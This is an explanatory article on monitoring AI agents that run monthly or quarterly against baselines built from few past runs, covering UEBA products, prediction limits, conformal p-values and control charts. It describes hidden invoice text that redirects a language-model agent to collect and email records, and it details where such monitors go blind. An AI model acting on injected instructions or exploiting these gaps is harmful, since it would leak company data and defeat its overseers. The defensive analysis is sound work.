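# Judging rarely run automated agents against their own past behaviour

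## How agents are monitored, and what changes when they run rarely

Behavioural monitoring guards computer systems against people and software that already hold valid credentials. A security team records what an account does, compares its latest activity with that record, and investigates when the two differ. The method needs plenty of past activity. An employee who signs in every morning generates enough within weeks, but a program that closes the books or reconciles accounts may run only once a month or once a quarter, which gives its owner twelve or four records after a full year.

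An agent is software that carries out a task by itself, using tools (such as a database query or an email service) and credentials. It may be a fixed script, which repeats the same steps every time, or a system built on a language model, which chooses its steps as it goes. A run is one complete execution of the agent's task, and it is the unit that a monitor has to judge. An agent's history is the record of its earlier runs. A baseline is a description of normal behaviour that a new run has to match, and it usually comes from the history. For example, if the history is twelve log files, the baseline might be "reads about 400 records and never sends email". Somebody has to decide which facts to include in the baseline.

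Suppose an agent that reconciles supplier invoices once a month has run 12 times. It read an average of 400 records per run, with a standard deviation of 20 (so most runs were within about 20 records of the average), and never sent an email. If its 13th run reads 470 records and sends an email, the people monitoring it have to decide whether these differences warrant an alert.

Both changes may have innocent explanations. The company may have taken on new suppliers, and somebody may have asked the agent to write to one of them about an invoice that did not match. Both could also result from text hidden in an invoice that instructs a language-model agent to collect extra records and mail them out. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes this route in general form, writing the agent's next action as a_t = π(h_t, G, T), where h_t is the sequence of actions and results so far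 within the run, G is the objective and T is the set of tools. Because the next action depends on earlier results, one manipulated result can redirect everything that follows, even though the agent's credentials and objective stay the same.

### What a monitor records

The usual features of a run are which tools the agent called and in what order, how much data it read, where it sent data, which credentials it used, and the timing. A monitor rarely has more information than this, and often has less. Liu and colleagues designed their detector for cases where the agent's prompts and internal reasoning are confidential. It uses logs from the gateway between the agent and its tools. These logs contain each tool's input and output and the relative order of the calls.

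They build two tests from such logs, and a run counts as normal only if it passes both. The structural test checks whether the tools and their order fit patterns from earlier runs, and the semantic test checks whether the steps make sense together. In their example, a hospital triage agent queries symptom keywords, analyses the patient's description and then recommends departments. A run fails the structural test if it recommends a department before querying the symptoms, and the semantic test if it follows a familiar order but sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department.

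Even in this small example, more than one order can be correct. A patient with ankle pain and psychological discomfort may go to orthopaedics and then psychiatry, or the other way round. The detector accepts either order of two tools only once its past runs contain both. With a dozen runs on record, one of the orders may not have come up yet, and the first run to use it can look like a deviation. Each of Liu and colleagues' two test scenarios contained 1,300 benign traces, as many as the invoice agent would produce in 108 years.

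The agent's 13th run departs from the baseline in two ways. The 470 records are an unusual amount of something the agent always does, (470 − 400) / 20 = 3.5 standard deviations above the mean. The email is a kind of action the agent had not taken in any of its 12 earlier runs, so there is no average or spread to measure it by.

### From employees to agents

The established form of this monitoring is user and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA), which builds a profile of normal activity for each person or machine on a network and flags departures from it. According to IBM's *What is user and entity behavior analytics (UEBA)?*, the tools build this baseline from large volumes of data from many sources, and are good at finding malicious insiders and attackers with stolen credentials, whose traffic resembles authorised traffic. Someone with a stolen password can log in but may then open unusual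 files or work at unusual hours. The approach suits people because their behaviour is regular. TechRadar's *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence*, an opinion piece by the field security chief of the UEBA vendor Exabeam, lists the regularities UEBA relied on: predictable hours, a consistent set of applications, familiar locations, and activity that fits the person's role.

Software accounts fit this scheme less well. Service accounts, the identities under which programs sign in, have no office hours, and neither do agents. The Exabeam author points out that activity at 3 am is no cause for suspicion in an agent, and that an agent may contact dozens of services within seconds as part of one workflow. He concludes that each agent has to be compared with its own pattern. Microsoft also notes that agents can obtain access without the device, location and multi-factor signals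 that its access rules use to judge human users.

Vendors quickly extended user and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA) to AI agents. Exabeam introduced a version in September 2025 through an integration with what is now Google's Gemini Enterprise, described as an "industry-first" in BetaNews' *Exabeam delivers greater insight into behavior of AI agents*. It added investigation timelines for agent activity in January 2026 (Exabeam, 2026), and by April it also covered ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, according to SiliconANGLE's *Exabeam expands Agent Behavior Analytics to secure AI agents* (2026). Microsoft's Entra ID Protection looks for anomalies in "service principals" (the identities of applications) as well as user accounts, and now has a separate report for risky agents.

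The documentation for that report shows what a per-agent baseline looks like in practice. Microsoft lists three detections based on the agent's own conduct: it targeted resources it does not usually access, it signed in more often than usual, or it tried and failed to access something it was not authorised to use. All three work offline, after the event. The invoice agent's email could plausibly trigger the detection for unfamiliar resources, if the email service counts as one. The sign-in detection is more awkward, because an agent that normally runs once a month doubles its usual frequency when someone has to restart it after a crash. Microsoft also keeps risk detections for at most 90 days unless the organisation exports them, so the flag from a quarterly agent's last run has nearly expired when the next run begins.

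### False alarms and detections

Two rates measure how well any such monitor works. The false-alarm rate is the share of normal runs it flags, and the detection rate is the share of abnormal runs it flags. Both are needed, since a monitor that flagged every run would have a perfect detection rate. Most monitors have a threshold that raises or lowers both rates together. If the team alerts on any run more than three standard deviations from the mean, the 470 records trigger an alert; at four standard deviations they do not. The higher threshold avoids some false alarms but also misses some real changes.

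A monitor with a high detection rate can still be useless if it raises too many false alarms. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) cites an earlier detector, trained on 35,000 synthetic traces, that had a false-alarm rate of 66.7% on benign data. At that rate, a monitor would raise about eight false alerts a year for an agent that runs monthly and never misbehaves, and people would stop reading them after the first few.

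Published results often give a single score instead of separate detection and false-alarm rates. Liu and colleagues report F1 scores of 0.93 and 0.96 for their two scenarios. F1 combines the detection rate with the share of alerts that were justified, and that share depends on how common abnormal runs are. In their dataset, 300 of every 1,600 runs were abnormal, almost one in five. In a company where perhaps one run in a thousand is abnormal, a far larger share of the same detector's alerts would be mistaken, even with the same false-alarm rate. A team needs both normal and abnormal runs to measure the two rates for its own agent. The invoice agent has twelve runs, presumably all normal.

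### New, short-lived, and rarely run

Three kinds of agent leave a monitor with little history, and people tend to discuss them as one problem.

A new agent has a short history. Products commonly handle this with a learning period, a stretch of time or a number of runs during which the monitor collects history and raises no alerts. An agent that runs every hour builds up enough history within days.

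A short-lived agent never builds up a history of its own, and waiting for more data does not help because the agent will not run again. Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* relays an example from a software company's security chief, of AI activity that lasts 30 seconds on a virtual machine. A team may see the network traffic but struggle to tell which agent produced it, especially if another process created the agent for a single job. The team has to identify the agent before it can judge whether the behaviour was normal.

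The invoice agent has neither problem. It has kept the same name and task for a year, and everyone can tell which runs were its own. But it has run so few times that the remedies that work elsewhere don't work well here. A learning period of a few weeks ends after a single run, and the monitor then treats the agent as familiar on the basis of one example. Waiting for more runs is possible but slow, since the agent takes two and a half years to reach 30. By then the supplier list has changed, and the software probably has too. With a language-model agent, two runs on the same task can also differ when nothing is wrong.

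An account's age can hide how few times its agent has run. After a year, an agent that runs hourly has run 8,760 times and one that runs monthly has run 12 times, but both accounts look established on any list sorted by creation date.

### How security teams say they are coping

The most direct evidence on how well companies baseline their agents is a survey that the security company Abnormal AI published on 5 November 2026. According to IT Brew, it sampled 525 cybersecurity professionals at organisations with more than 1,000 employees. Abnormal AI has an interest in the results because it sells behavioural monitoring. A month before publishing the survey, it had expanded its AI oversight range with additions including a product called AI Agent Security (Lagonsin, 2026, *Abnormal AI expands security suite with five products*).

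Abnormal AI reports that 46% of respondents called themselves "not at all effective" at establishing what normal behaviour looks like for AI agents. Help Net Security reports that about two in five rated their organisations very or extremely effective, which leaves only about one in seven in between. This is surprising, since one would expect most people to choose a moderate rating in a self-assessment. Respondents may have had very different agents in mind, since a handful of fixed scripts is much easier to baseline than a fleet of language-model assistants.

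Press reports also word the result differently. Geller (2026), in *Companies struggle to know what normal looks like for AI agents*, describes the 46% as "unable" to establish safe baselines, which is a stronger claim than saying they rated their own effectiveness as low. IT Brew reports that 43.6% had difficulty defining normal agent behaviour, a lower figure that may come from a separate question about obstacles.

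Other answers in the survey seem at odds with the 46%. About 87% of respondents said that behavioural baselining in general was mostly or comprehensively in operation at their organisation, and about 72% thought they were better prepared to detect unusual behaviour from non-human identities than from people. Yet 76.2% kept baselines for user sign-ins, while only about half kept them for AI agents, with similar figures for service accounts. These are respondents' opinions about their own employers, not measured false-alarm or detection rates, but they suggest that many monthly agents have no baseline at all. Patricia Titus, a field security chief at Abnormal AI, told IT Brew that current detection tools "lean more toward human behavior" and that companies lack a good inventory of their agents. Agents that run once a quarter are presumably among the easiest to leave out.

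The survey also gives a rough idea of how long a false alarm takes to handle. Just over half of the respondents said their organisations typically needed at least four hours from detecting a behavioural anomaly to finishing the investigation and repair. The figure covers all behavioural anomalies, including those of people. Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026) reports longer times for insider incidents, a narrower category. The 600 security chiefs surveyed by Trellix, another vendor, put detection at about seven hours and response at another eight. Confirmed incidents should take longer than false alarms, so four hours is the better estimate for a false alarm. A company with 200 agents that each run once a month and a false-alarm rate of 5% would have ten false alarms a month, or about forty hours of work.

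Much of that work is finding out what the agent was supposed to do. A log can show that the invoice agent sent an email, but a reviewer needs to know the agent's assignment to tell whether it had a reason to send it. The person who wrote the assignment may not have thought about it since the previous year.

In the survey coverage, a healthcare security leader said that an authorised user might access the organisation's systems several times in three months and then stay away for six months or a year. A monitor that treats a return after a long absence as suspicious will flag someone who is doing their job. Rarely run agents raise a similar problem, but the healthcare user has no timetable, while the invoice agent is scheduled to run once a month. A rule that flags long gaps could therefore flag the agent twelve times a year for running on schedule. If the rule included the schedule, it would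 ignore those gaps and flag a run that came two weeks early.

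## What a short history can and cannot show

The invoice agent's first 12 runs read an average of 400 records, with a standard deviation of 20. Its 13th run read 470, which is 3.5 standard deviations above the average and plainly abnormal by a common rule of thumb. If record counts follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), only about one ordinary run in 2,150 would be that far from the mean. But this calculation treats 400 and 20 as the agent's true mean and standard deviation, when both are estimates from 12 runs. Another year of the same work could have produced a mean of 392 and a standard deviation of 26, which would put 470 records only 3 standard deviations above the mean.

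Statisticians can calculate how much such errors matter. The results limit what anyone can conclude from 12 runs, whichever monitoring product they use.

### Limits for one new run

Prediction limits are the range in which the next normal run should fall with a stated probability, allowing for error in the estimated mean and spread. If normal runs are independent and follow a normal distribution with a fixed mean and standard deviation σ, a new run varies around that mean with variance σ², and the average of n past runs varies around it with variance σ²/n. The difference between the new run and the average therefore has variance σ²(1 + 1/n) and standard deviation σ√(1 + 1/n).

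Nobody knows σ, so the team has to use the standard deviation of the past runs, s. If s happens to be too small, an ordinary run looks extreme. The t distribution allows for this. It resembles the normal distribution but has heavier tails, and the tails get heavier as the number of runs falls. Its shape depends on n − 1, the "degrees of freedom". With x̄ for the average of the past runs, the prediction limits are

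x̄ ± t(n−1) · s · √(1 + 1/n)

where t(n−1) is the multiplier that leaves the chosen share of normal runs outside the limits.

Many monitors set limits three standard deviations from the mean, which would flag 0.27% of normal runs if the mean and spread were known exactly. For the invoice agent, that gives limits of 340 and 460 records. Because the mean and spread are estimated from only 12 runs, these limits flag about 1.5% of normal runs, more than five times the intended rate. To get back to 0.27%, the team needs a multiplier of 3.85 instead of 3. Multiplying 3.85 by 1.04 (the square root of 1 + 1/12) and by the standard deviation of 20 gives 80 records on either side, or limits of about 320 and 480, so the run with 470 records passes.

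They pass only because the target false-alarm rate of 0.27% is so low. A team that accepts false alarms on 1% of normal runs would have limits of 335 and 465, and it would investigate. A normal run falls at least 70 records from the average of 12 others about 0.6% of the time, or one in 160, which is fairly unusual but much more likely than one in 2,150.

A quarterly agent has four runs after a year. If those four also had a mean of 400 and a standard deviation of 20, limits at three standard deviations would flag 7.5% of normal runs. The correct limits, which would flag only 0.27%, would run from 194 to 606. The agent could then read 50% fewer or 50% more records than usual without triggering an alert. The table gives the same calculation for longer histories. Its last column shows how often the correct limits detect an abnormal run that lies three true standard deviations above the true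 mean.

| Past runs | Normal runs outside 340 to 460 | Limits that flag 0.27% of normal runs | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.5% | 194 to 606 | 4% |
| 12 | 1.5% | 320 to 480 | 25% |
| 30 | 0.6% | 333 to 467 | 39% |
| 100 | 0.4% | 338 to 462 | 47% |
| True mean and spread known | 0.27% | 340 to 460 | 50% |

With 30 runs behind it, the same mean and the same spread, a reading of 470 would fall outside the limits.

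If a company has 200 agents that each run once a month and have 12 runs on record, uncorrected three-standard-deviation limits on one feature produce about three false alarms a month, when the team expected roughly one every two months. If each agent has only four runs on record, the limits produce 15 false alarms a month.

### Why the average time between false alarms looks safe

Factory engineers met this problem decades before security teams did. Their control charts plot measurements from a production process in order and raise an alarm when one falls outside fixed limits, usually three standard deviations from the mean. In *On the Sample Size Problem for X and X Shewhart Control Charts*, Quesenberry (1992) asked how much past data such a chart needs before its estimated limits work like the true ones, and an engineer can safely switch to fixed limits from a chart that updates after each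 measurement.

The usual advice at the time was 20 to 30 samples of five measurements each. An agent produces one measurement per run, so Quesenberry's simulations of single measurements are the relevant ones. He drew N values from a normal distribution, calculated limits from them, and then drew further values from the same distribution until one fell outside. Every such alarm was false, because nothing had changed. He repeated this many times and recorded how many values it took to reach the first false alarm. (He estimated the spread from the differences between consecutive values instead of from s, so his figures do not carry over exactly to the limits above.)

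With the true limits, the first false alarm comes after 370 values on average, with a standard deviation of 370. When Quesenberry estimated the limits from 100 values, the average rose to 574, but the standard deviation rose more, to 1,218. With 300 values, the average was 428 and the standard deviation 561, and with 2,000 values they were 379 and 398.

The average time between false alarms rises because a few charts go a very long time without one. Each chart keeps the limits it started with, which may be too narrow or too wide. For example, two agents may have the same true behaviour but different limits. One has narrow limits that flag 2% of normal runs, so it goes 50 runs between false alarms on average. The other has wide limits that flag 0.05%, so it goes 2,000. The average of 1,025 runs is almost three times the intended 370, but the first agent's team still gets a false alarm about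 every 50 runs, and the average false-alarm rate is about 1%, nearly four times the intended rate.

A standard deviation well above the average indicates this mixture, because the two are almost equal for a chart with the true limits. Quesenberry recommended at least 300 values to keep early false alarms to a reasonable level, and found that estimated limits behaved essentially like true ones only at about 2,000. An agent that runs monthly takes 25 years to reach 300 runs, and one that runs quarterly takes 75.

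In *Effects of Standard Deviation Estimation on The X̅ Control Chart*, Jardim, Chakraborti and Epprecht derived the distribution of the actual false-alarm rate for a chart with a known mean and an estimated spread. With ten degrees of freedom, close to the invoice agent's 11, one user in 20 gets a rate above 5.97% from limits meant to give 0.27%. Applying their formula to the quarterly agent's three degrees of freedom raises the 5.97% to about 30%. Both figures are too low for agents, because their true mean is also unknown.

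Jardim and colleagues propose widening the limits until the actual false-alarm rate is unlikely to exceed the target. For the invoice agent, a 95% chance of staying at or below 0.27% requires limits 4.65 standard deviations from the mean, at about 307 and 493. The limits must be slightly wider if the team also allows for error in the mean. Limits this wide protect a team whose history happens to understate the agent's normal variation, but they also miss more real changes.

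Small changes are hard to detect even with perfect limits. In Quesenberry's simulations, a permanent rise of one standard deviation took an average of 44 further values to trigger an alarm when the limits were exactly right, and 91 when they were estimated from 50 past values. If the invoice agent began reading 420 records every month, the team would wait more than three and a half years on average for an alert, even if it knew the agent's true mean and spread. A permanent rise of three standard deviations took only two values on average. Limits on single runs are therefore useful for detecting large changes, but detecting gradual ones requires an additional method.

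### Ranking runs without a normal distribution

The calculations so far have assumed a normal distribution, which 12 runs cannot confirm. The limits lie at values so extreme that they turn up once in hundreds of runs, so 12 runs contain almost no information about them. Record counts could easily be skewed, for example if some suppliers send most of their invoices at the end of the financial year.

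Conformal anomaly detection avoids the assumption by using ranks. As Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, explain, the method takes a strangeness score from any detector and turns it into a probability by comparing it with the scores of known normal cases. The conformal p-value of a new run is

p = (1 + number of past runs at least as strange as the new one) / (n + 1)

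and the monitor flags the run if p is at or below the chosen false-alarm rate.

The method requires the runs to be exchangeable, which means that their order carries no information. If the invoice agent's 13 runs are exchangeable, each was equally likely to be the strangest, so the chance that the latest run would be the strangest is 1/13. This argument holds whatever the shape of the distribution, but it fails if the agent's work has changed over the year. We assume for now that it has not.

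Suppose a run's strangeness score is the number of records it read, so that higher counts are stranger. Among 12 values with a standard deviation of 20, none can lie more than 63.5 from their mean, so no earlier run read more than 463 records and the 13th run must rank first. Its p-value is 1/13, or 7.7%. Under the normal distribution, the chance of a reading this far above the average was about 0.3%. The entire difference comes from assuming a normal distribution, which the team cannot check.

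No run can get a p-value below 1/13, or 7.7%, with this history. Even if the agent had read 470,000 records, the p-value would still be 7.7%, because a run can rank no higher than first. With n past runs, the lowest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1). A false-alarm rate of 5% therefore requires at least 19 past runs, and 1% requires 99, which is over eight years of monthly runs or almost 25 years of quarterly ones. Matching the 0.27% false-alarm rate of three-standard-deviation limits would require 370 past runs.

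A team that sets the false-alarm rate at 1% and has only 12 runs gets a monitor that never raises an alert. To an observer, it looks as if the monitor controls false alarms very well. Thai and Nguyen (2026), in *How Many Categories Are Enough?*, show the same effect in industrial inspection, where a system has to spot defective products after seeing a few photographs of normal ones. The lowest target rate at which the system can flag anything is 20% with four photographs and 11% with eight. At target rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, it produced no false alarms and detected no defects.

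The false-alarm rate could still exceed the target even when the target was no lower than the floor. With four comparison photographs and a target of 20%, Thai and Nguyen measured false alarms on 34% of normal images in one dataset when they added visual noise to the test images but not to the comparison images. In a second dataset, the rate stayed between 13% and 15% under all four kinds of image distortion they tried.

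### One history out of many

Even when the runs are exchangeable, the conformal guarantee on the false-alarm rate holds only on average over all the histories the agent might have had, and a team has only one of them. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2022) describes how far the actual rate for a particular history can differ from that average.

Suppose the team flags any run that reads more records than all 12 previous ones. The actual rate of false alarms, meaning the share of normal runs flagged, will be low if the 12 happened to include an unusually high count and high if all 12 were on the low side. The rate is above some value x only if all 12 past runs fell below the level that a share x of normal runs exceed, which has probability (1 − x)¹². The rate therefore follows a Beta(1, 12) distribution, as in the general result that Bates and colleagues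 give for thresholds of this kind.

The distribution has a mean of 1/13, which matches the guarantee, but it is wide. Half of all teams in this position would have an actual rate below 5.6%, about 28% would have a rate above 10%, and about 7% would have a rate above 20%. The team cannot tell from its history where in this range it falls. For a quarterly agent with four runs, the chance of a rate above 20% is 41%.

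More data helps slowly. A 1% threshold becomes usable once an agent has 99 runs, but there is still a 14% chance that its actual false-alarm rate is above 2%. Bates and colleagues note that even with 1,600 comparison cases, a 1% threshold may well flag more than 1.5% of normal cases.

They also offer a correction that raises the p-values to make them valid, with a probability the user chooses, for the history at hand and not only on average. In their test with 1,000 comparison cases, it raises the lowest possible p-value from 0.1% to about 0.5%. With 12 runs and a 90% guarantee, the version they recommend raises the lowest possible p-value from 7.7% to 32%. A monitor using this version could issue alerts only if the team accepted false alarms on almost a third of normal runs.

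### Getting more from the same runs

The raw record count needs no baseline, but most monitors score a run by its distance from a baseline fitted to past runs. Those past runs helped set the baseline, so they tend to lie closer to it than a new run does, even when the new run is normal. The standard solution is to split the history. Six of the invoice agent's runs could set the baseline, and the other six could supply the scores for comparison. This preserves the guarantee but raises the floor from 1/13 to 1/7, about 14%.

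*Leave-One-Out-, Bootstrap- and Cross-Conformal Anomaly Detectors* (Hennhöfer and Preisach, 2024) defines variants that use every past run both to fit baselines and to provide scores for comparison. With a history of 12 runs, the leave-one-out variant sets aside each run in turn, fits a baseline to the other 11, and scores the run it set aside. It then scores the new run against a baseline fitted to all 12. A more careful version scores the new run against each of the 12 partial baselines, so that each comparison uses the same baseline for the new run and the past run. The cross-conformal variant sets aside groups of runs instead of single ones. The bootstrap variant fits baselines to many random samples drawn from the history with replacement, and scores each past run only with baselines whose samples did not include it.

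These variants keep the six runs that splitting would use up, so the smallest p-value any of them can give is again 1/13. They lose the exact guarantee because the same runs serve as both baseline and comparison. Hennhöfer and Preisach rely on experiments to show that the p-values are dependable in practice.

The experiments used eight public datasets and allowed 10% of alerts to be false. With a nearest-neighbour detector on the smallest dataset, splitting found 7% of the anomalies and leave-one-out found 60%. On another small dataset, the figures were 0.6% and 27.5%. The share of false alerts clearly exceeded the target only once, when one of the bootstrap variants reached 19% on a larger dataset. The gains from leave-one-out are large, but even the smallest dataset had 223 observations, far more than the invoice agent will ever have.

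Thai and Nguyen's photographs are closer to the agent's situation. With four clean comparison photographs and clean test images, leave-one-out thresholds set for a 20% false alarm rate flagged 21% of normal images in one dataset. The rate rose to 26% in the more careful version, which used the same partial baselines for both sides of the comparison. With so few examples, leave-one-out can be noticeably off target even when nobody has altered the images.

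The full-conformal method, which the leave-one-out variants approximate, keeps the exact guarantee and is practical for an agent that runs once a month. The monitor adds the new run to the 12 past runs and scores each of the 13 against a baseline fitted to the other 12. Because all 13 scores are computed the same way, the ranking argument applies exactly, though the smallest possible p-value is still 1/13. Researchers often avoid this method because it refits the baselines for every new case, which is slow with large datasets and complex detectors, but refitting 13 simple baselines once a month takes almost no computing time.

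A team may also want to give more weight to the past runs that most resemble the new one, for instance because the agent's workload has grown. *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation* (Hennhöfer and Preisach, 2026) shows that this makes the shortage worse. Weighting reduces the effective number of past cases, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. If the team gives full weight to the invoice agent's last three runs and a quarter of that to the other nine, the effective number falls from 12 to fewer than eight. For a new run with full weight, the floor rises from 7.7% to 16%.

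In their tests, ordinary conformal p-values detected no anomalies on four of nine datasets, with or without weights. On a fifth, the unweighted method found 28% of the anomalies and the weighted method found none. These tests judged whole batches of cases at once, which requires much lower p-values than judging a single run. One dataset had 106 normal cases for comparison and 56 cases to judge, so a lone anomaly needed a p-value below about 0.2%, but the lowest the unweighted method could give was 0.9%. Judging the invoice agent's single run is easier in this respect, but there is only about a ninth as much data.

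Two known methods get around the floor, but neither adds information. In the first, the monitor draws its p-value at random between zero and 1/13 when the new run is the strangest so far. This keeps the guarantee and makes a 1% threshold usable, but the threshold would flag only 13% of such runs. The monitor would be as likely to miss the run with 470,000 records as the one with 470, because the outcome would depend on the draw. Hennhöfer and Preisach found that this randomness can hide real anomalies.

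The second is to smooth the past scores. Their preferred method replaces each one with a small bell-shaped curve and takes the area beyond the new score as its p-value, which then has no floor. The method recovered many of the missed detections. With weights, it found 42% of the anomalies in the dataset with 106 comparison cases. However, it is only guaranteed to be valid as the number of past cases grows without limit, and Hennhöfer and colleagues warn in their 2026 introduction that the smoothed variant in their software is not a conformal method. With 12 runs, the p-value depends heavily on the width of the curves. If the invoice agent's highest past count was 435 and the width is 10 records, that run adds about 1 in 50,000 to the p-value of a run with 470. With a width of 20, it adds about 1 in 300. Smoothing avoids assuming a normal distribution but requires an assumption about width,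 and 12 runs are too few to check either assumption.

### Actions the agent has never taken

Prediction limits and ranks do not help judge the email sent on the 13th run. The only relevant fact is that none of the 12 earlier runs sent one.

Suppose that a normal run sends an email with probability q, independently of the other runs. The chance of 12 monthly runs without an email is then (1 − q)¹², which is almost zero if q is 50% but 28% if q is 10%. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of q at which this chance falls to 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/12), or 22%. An agent with this history could therefore still normally send an email in more than one run in five, or two to three times a year. For an agent with four quarterly runs, the bound is 53%.

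A more sophisticated method cannot improve on this without further assumptions. Thai and Nguyen prove that after n cases without an error, any fixed 95% upper bound that holds for every distribution must be at least 1 − 0.05^(1/n). By this formula, an agent that runs monthly would need 59 runs without an email, or almost five years, to bring the bound down to 5%, and 299 runs to bring it down to 1%.

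A team can get a lower figure by adding an assumption. If it considers all values of q equally likely before the first run, a rule attributed to Laplace gives a 1/14 chance, about 7%, of an email on the 13th run. A team that starts out believing that invoice agents rarely send emails would get an even lower estimate. With 12 runs, the estimate depends heavily on the starting belief, so the team needs a reason for that belief from outside the agent's history.

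In the formula, n should count runs, not the reads within them. Reads in the same run share a task and instructions, so they are not separate opportunities to observe the agent's behaviour. The invoice agent has read about 4,800 records without sending an email, but using 4,800 as n would give a bound of 0.06%, which its history does not support. Thai and Nguyen had the same problem when they tried to set thresholds for a new type of product using photographs of other types. They had dozens of photographs or more, but from only three or four product types. They could set a usable threshold for 37% to 60% of their targets, depending on the dataset, when they treated each photograph as a separate case, but for none when they counted product types, which is the count that matters for a new product.

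The bound also affects the popular rule of flagging anything an agent does for the first time. The rule works fairly well for a single action, because the chance that a normal agent avoids the action for 12 runs and then takes it on the 13th is q(1 − q)¹², which is never more than 2.9%. But a monitor watches many actions, including the use of every tool, destination and credential. If 20 harmless actions each occur independently in one normal run out of 50, the chance that at least one first appears on the 13th run is 27%. A language-model agent that chooses its own steps may have far more than 20 such actions.

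So the email is weaker evidence than it first appears, especially if the team found it by looking through everything the agent did. It would be stronger evidence if the team had decided in advance to watch for emails. Ignoring first-time actions altogether would still be a mistake, because anyone stealing supplier records has to send them somewhere, probably to a new destination.

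## Judging an agent only by its own runs

Twelve runs are weak evidence of what an agent normally does, but they come from the agent being judged. No other program reads this company's supplier invoices with the same instructions, data and permissions. The payroll agent may read 5,000 records per run and email every employee, but that doesn't help anyone decide whether the invoice agent should read 470 records or write to a supplier.

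With a standard deviation of 20 records, the average of 12 runs is typically about 6 records away from the agent's true mean (20 divided by the square root of 12). An average from other agents is a worse guide if it is more than 6 records away from that mean, even if it is based on thousands of runs. Few agents that do a different job would have an average that close to this agent's true mean.

Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* also recommends a separate baseline for each agent, because agents that answer questions from documents and agents that write code behave so differently that a shared threshold would cause false alarms or missed detections. It suggests recording different features for different agents, such as the number of outbound emails for a customer-support agent and the number of executed commands for a coding agent.

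A team that accepts this argument can wait until the agent has run more often, use charts designed for very few measurements, or add up weak evidence from successive runs.

### Waiting for more runs

Monitoring products usually define the learning period in days. Microsoft's detection of suspicious sign-ins by applications spends between 2 and 60 days learning how each application usually signs in. AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP02 Establish proactive anomaly detection for agent cost patterns*, which is about spending and not security, recommends collecting two to four weeks of data before setting a threshold. According to Skyhigh Security's *Frequently Asked Questions about Anomalies*, the company's cloud-monitoring product sets a user's baseline after 30 days and raises no anomalies before then.

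The monitor starts raising alerts about an agent after 60 days. In that time, an hourly agent completes 1,440 runs, the invoice agent about two, and a quarterly agent at most one. Microsoft's detection looks for unfamiliar properties such as a new network address, country, target resource or type of credential. If the invoice agent's first two runs used the same server, a third run from the server next to it would have an unfamiliar address.

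Thresholds on amounts do no better. AWS suggests a warning at two standard deviations from the mean and a critical alert at three. After four weeks, a monthly agent has usually run once, which is too few runs to calculate a standard deviation. After two runs, limits at two standard deviations would flag 35% of normal runs, and limits at three would flag 25%. AWS rightly warns that detectors with too little history produce false positives that erode confidence in the whole system, but four weeks is too little history for a monthly agent.

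Counting runs would make more sense than counting days, and some tools do something like it. For a cloud service that is new to an organisation, Skyhigh Security requires 1,000 activities as well as seven days. Behavioral AI, a small open-source monitor, learns from 50 completed agent turns by default, and Agentomaly needs at least 100 recorded runs. For control charts, *A Review of Artificial Intelligence Impacting Statistical Process Monitoring and Future Directions* (2025) gives a standard guideline of 100 to 125 observations.

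Research detectors use far more runs. In *SKYNET*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on 4,494 normal runs and kept another 1,124 for validation and testing. The detector turns each run into a graph of steps and dependencies, groups the normal graphs into 150 clusters, and flags a new run that lies too far from all of them. The invoice agent would need more than 12 years to produce even one run per cluster.

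| History | Runs | Time for a monthly agent | Time for a quarterly agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Behavioral AI* default, at one turn per run | 50 | 4 years | 12.5 years |
| Agentomaly minimum | 100 | 8 years | 25 years |
| Control-chart guideline | 100 to 125 | 8 to 10 years | 25 to 31 years |
| Zhang and colleagues' training set | 4,494 | 375 years | 1,124 years |

With all that history, the detector flagged 0.89% of normal test runs, or about five out of 562. It caught every abnormal run in two of its three test collections and 83% in the third, where it did worse on indirect prompt injection, such as hidden instructions in an invoice. The normal runs came from three public task environments rather than from a single agent's history. A team therefore cannot use these results to predict how well the detector would work after waiting for one agent to accumulate runs.

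For some features, waiting for more runs may not be enough. In *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of the S2 Control Chart with Estimated Parameters*, Faraz, Woodall and Heuchenne studied charts that monitor how much a process varies. They found that no realistic amount of initial data gives confidence that the time between false alarms will be close to its intended value.

Waiting also has a drawback, because the monitor detects nothing until it starts raising alerts. *agentnorm*, one developer's open-source library for monitoring agents, comes with measurements of this drawback. The library checks how much data a run returned, the order of its tool calls, whose data it touched, whether it used an unfamiliar tool, and how many calls it made. Call counts differ so much between agents that, in one live deployment, the call-count check flagged 54% of normal runs from an agent it had no history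 for. The developer therefore switched that check off for any agent version without a history.

He then measured what this missed by planting anomalies in the runs of simulated agents, with a target false-alarm rate of 1%. When the agent had a history, the library detected every run in which the agent repeated one call ten times, and 98.7% of runs with three extra copies of ordinary calls. When the agent's version was new to the library, the checks on call order and call counts were both off, and the library detected neither kind of anomaly in any of 1,000 runs. An agent that runs once a month could go years with both checks off.

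*agentnorm* can raise some alerts before an agent has a long history. If a team asks for a threshold that flags 0.2% of normal runs, the library needs 500 runs to set it (almost 42 years for the invoice agent). With fewer, it uses the highest score so far as the threshold and warns that the false-alarm rate will exceed the target. For an agent with 12 runs, each check flags an average of one normal run in 13. Even with a long history, the library can miss large changes. In the same simulations, which used thousands of runs, a single result ten times its usual size triggered an alert only 4.8% of the time, because result sizes varied so widely.

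### Charts that start with the third run

Factories that make small batches cannot wait for 100 measurements, because a batch may end at 30. Engineers developed self-starting control charts for these factories. The charts test each new measurement against the mean and spread estimated from the earlier ones, then update those estimates, so they need no separate learning period.

Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, a set of university course notes, gives the version that Quesenberry published in 1991. For the nth run, which reads x records, let x̄ and s be the mean and standard deviation of the n − 1 runs before it. The chart calculates

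T = (x − x̄) / s

Q = Φ⁻¹[ F( √((n − 1)/n) · T ) ]

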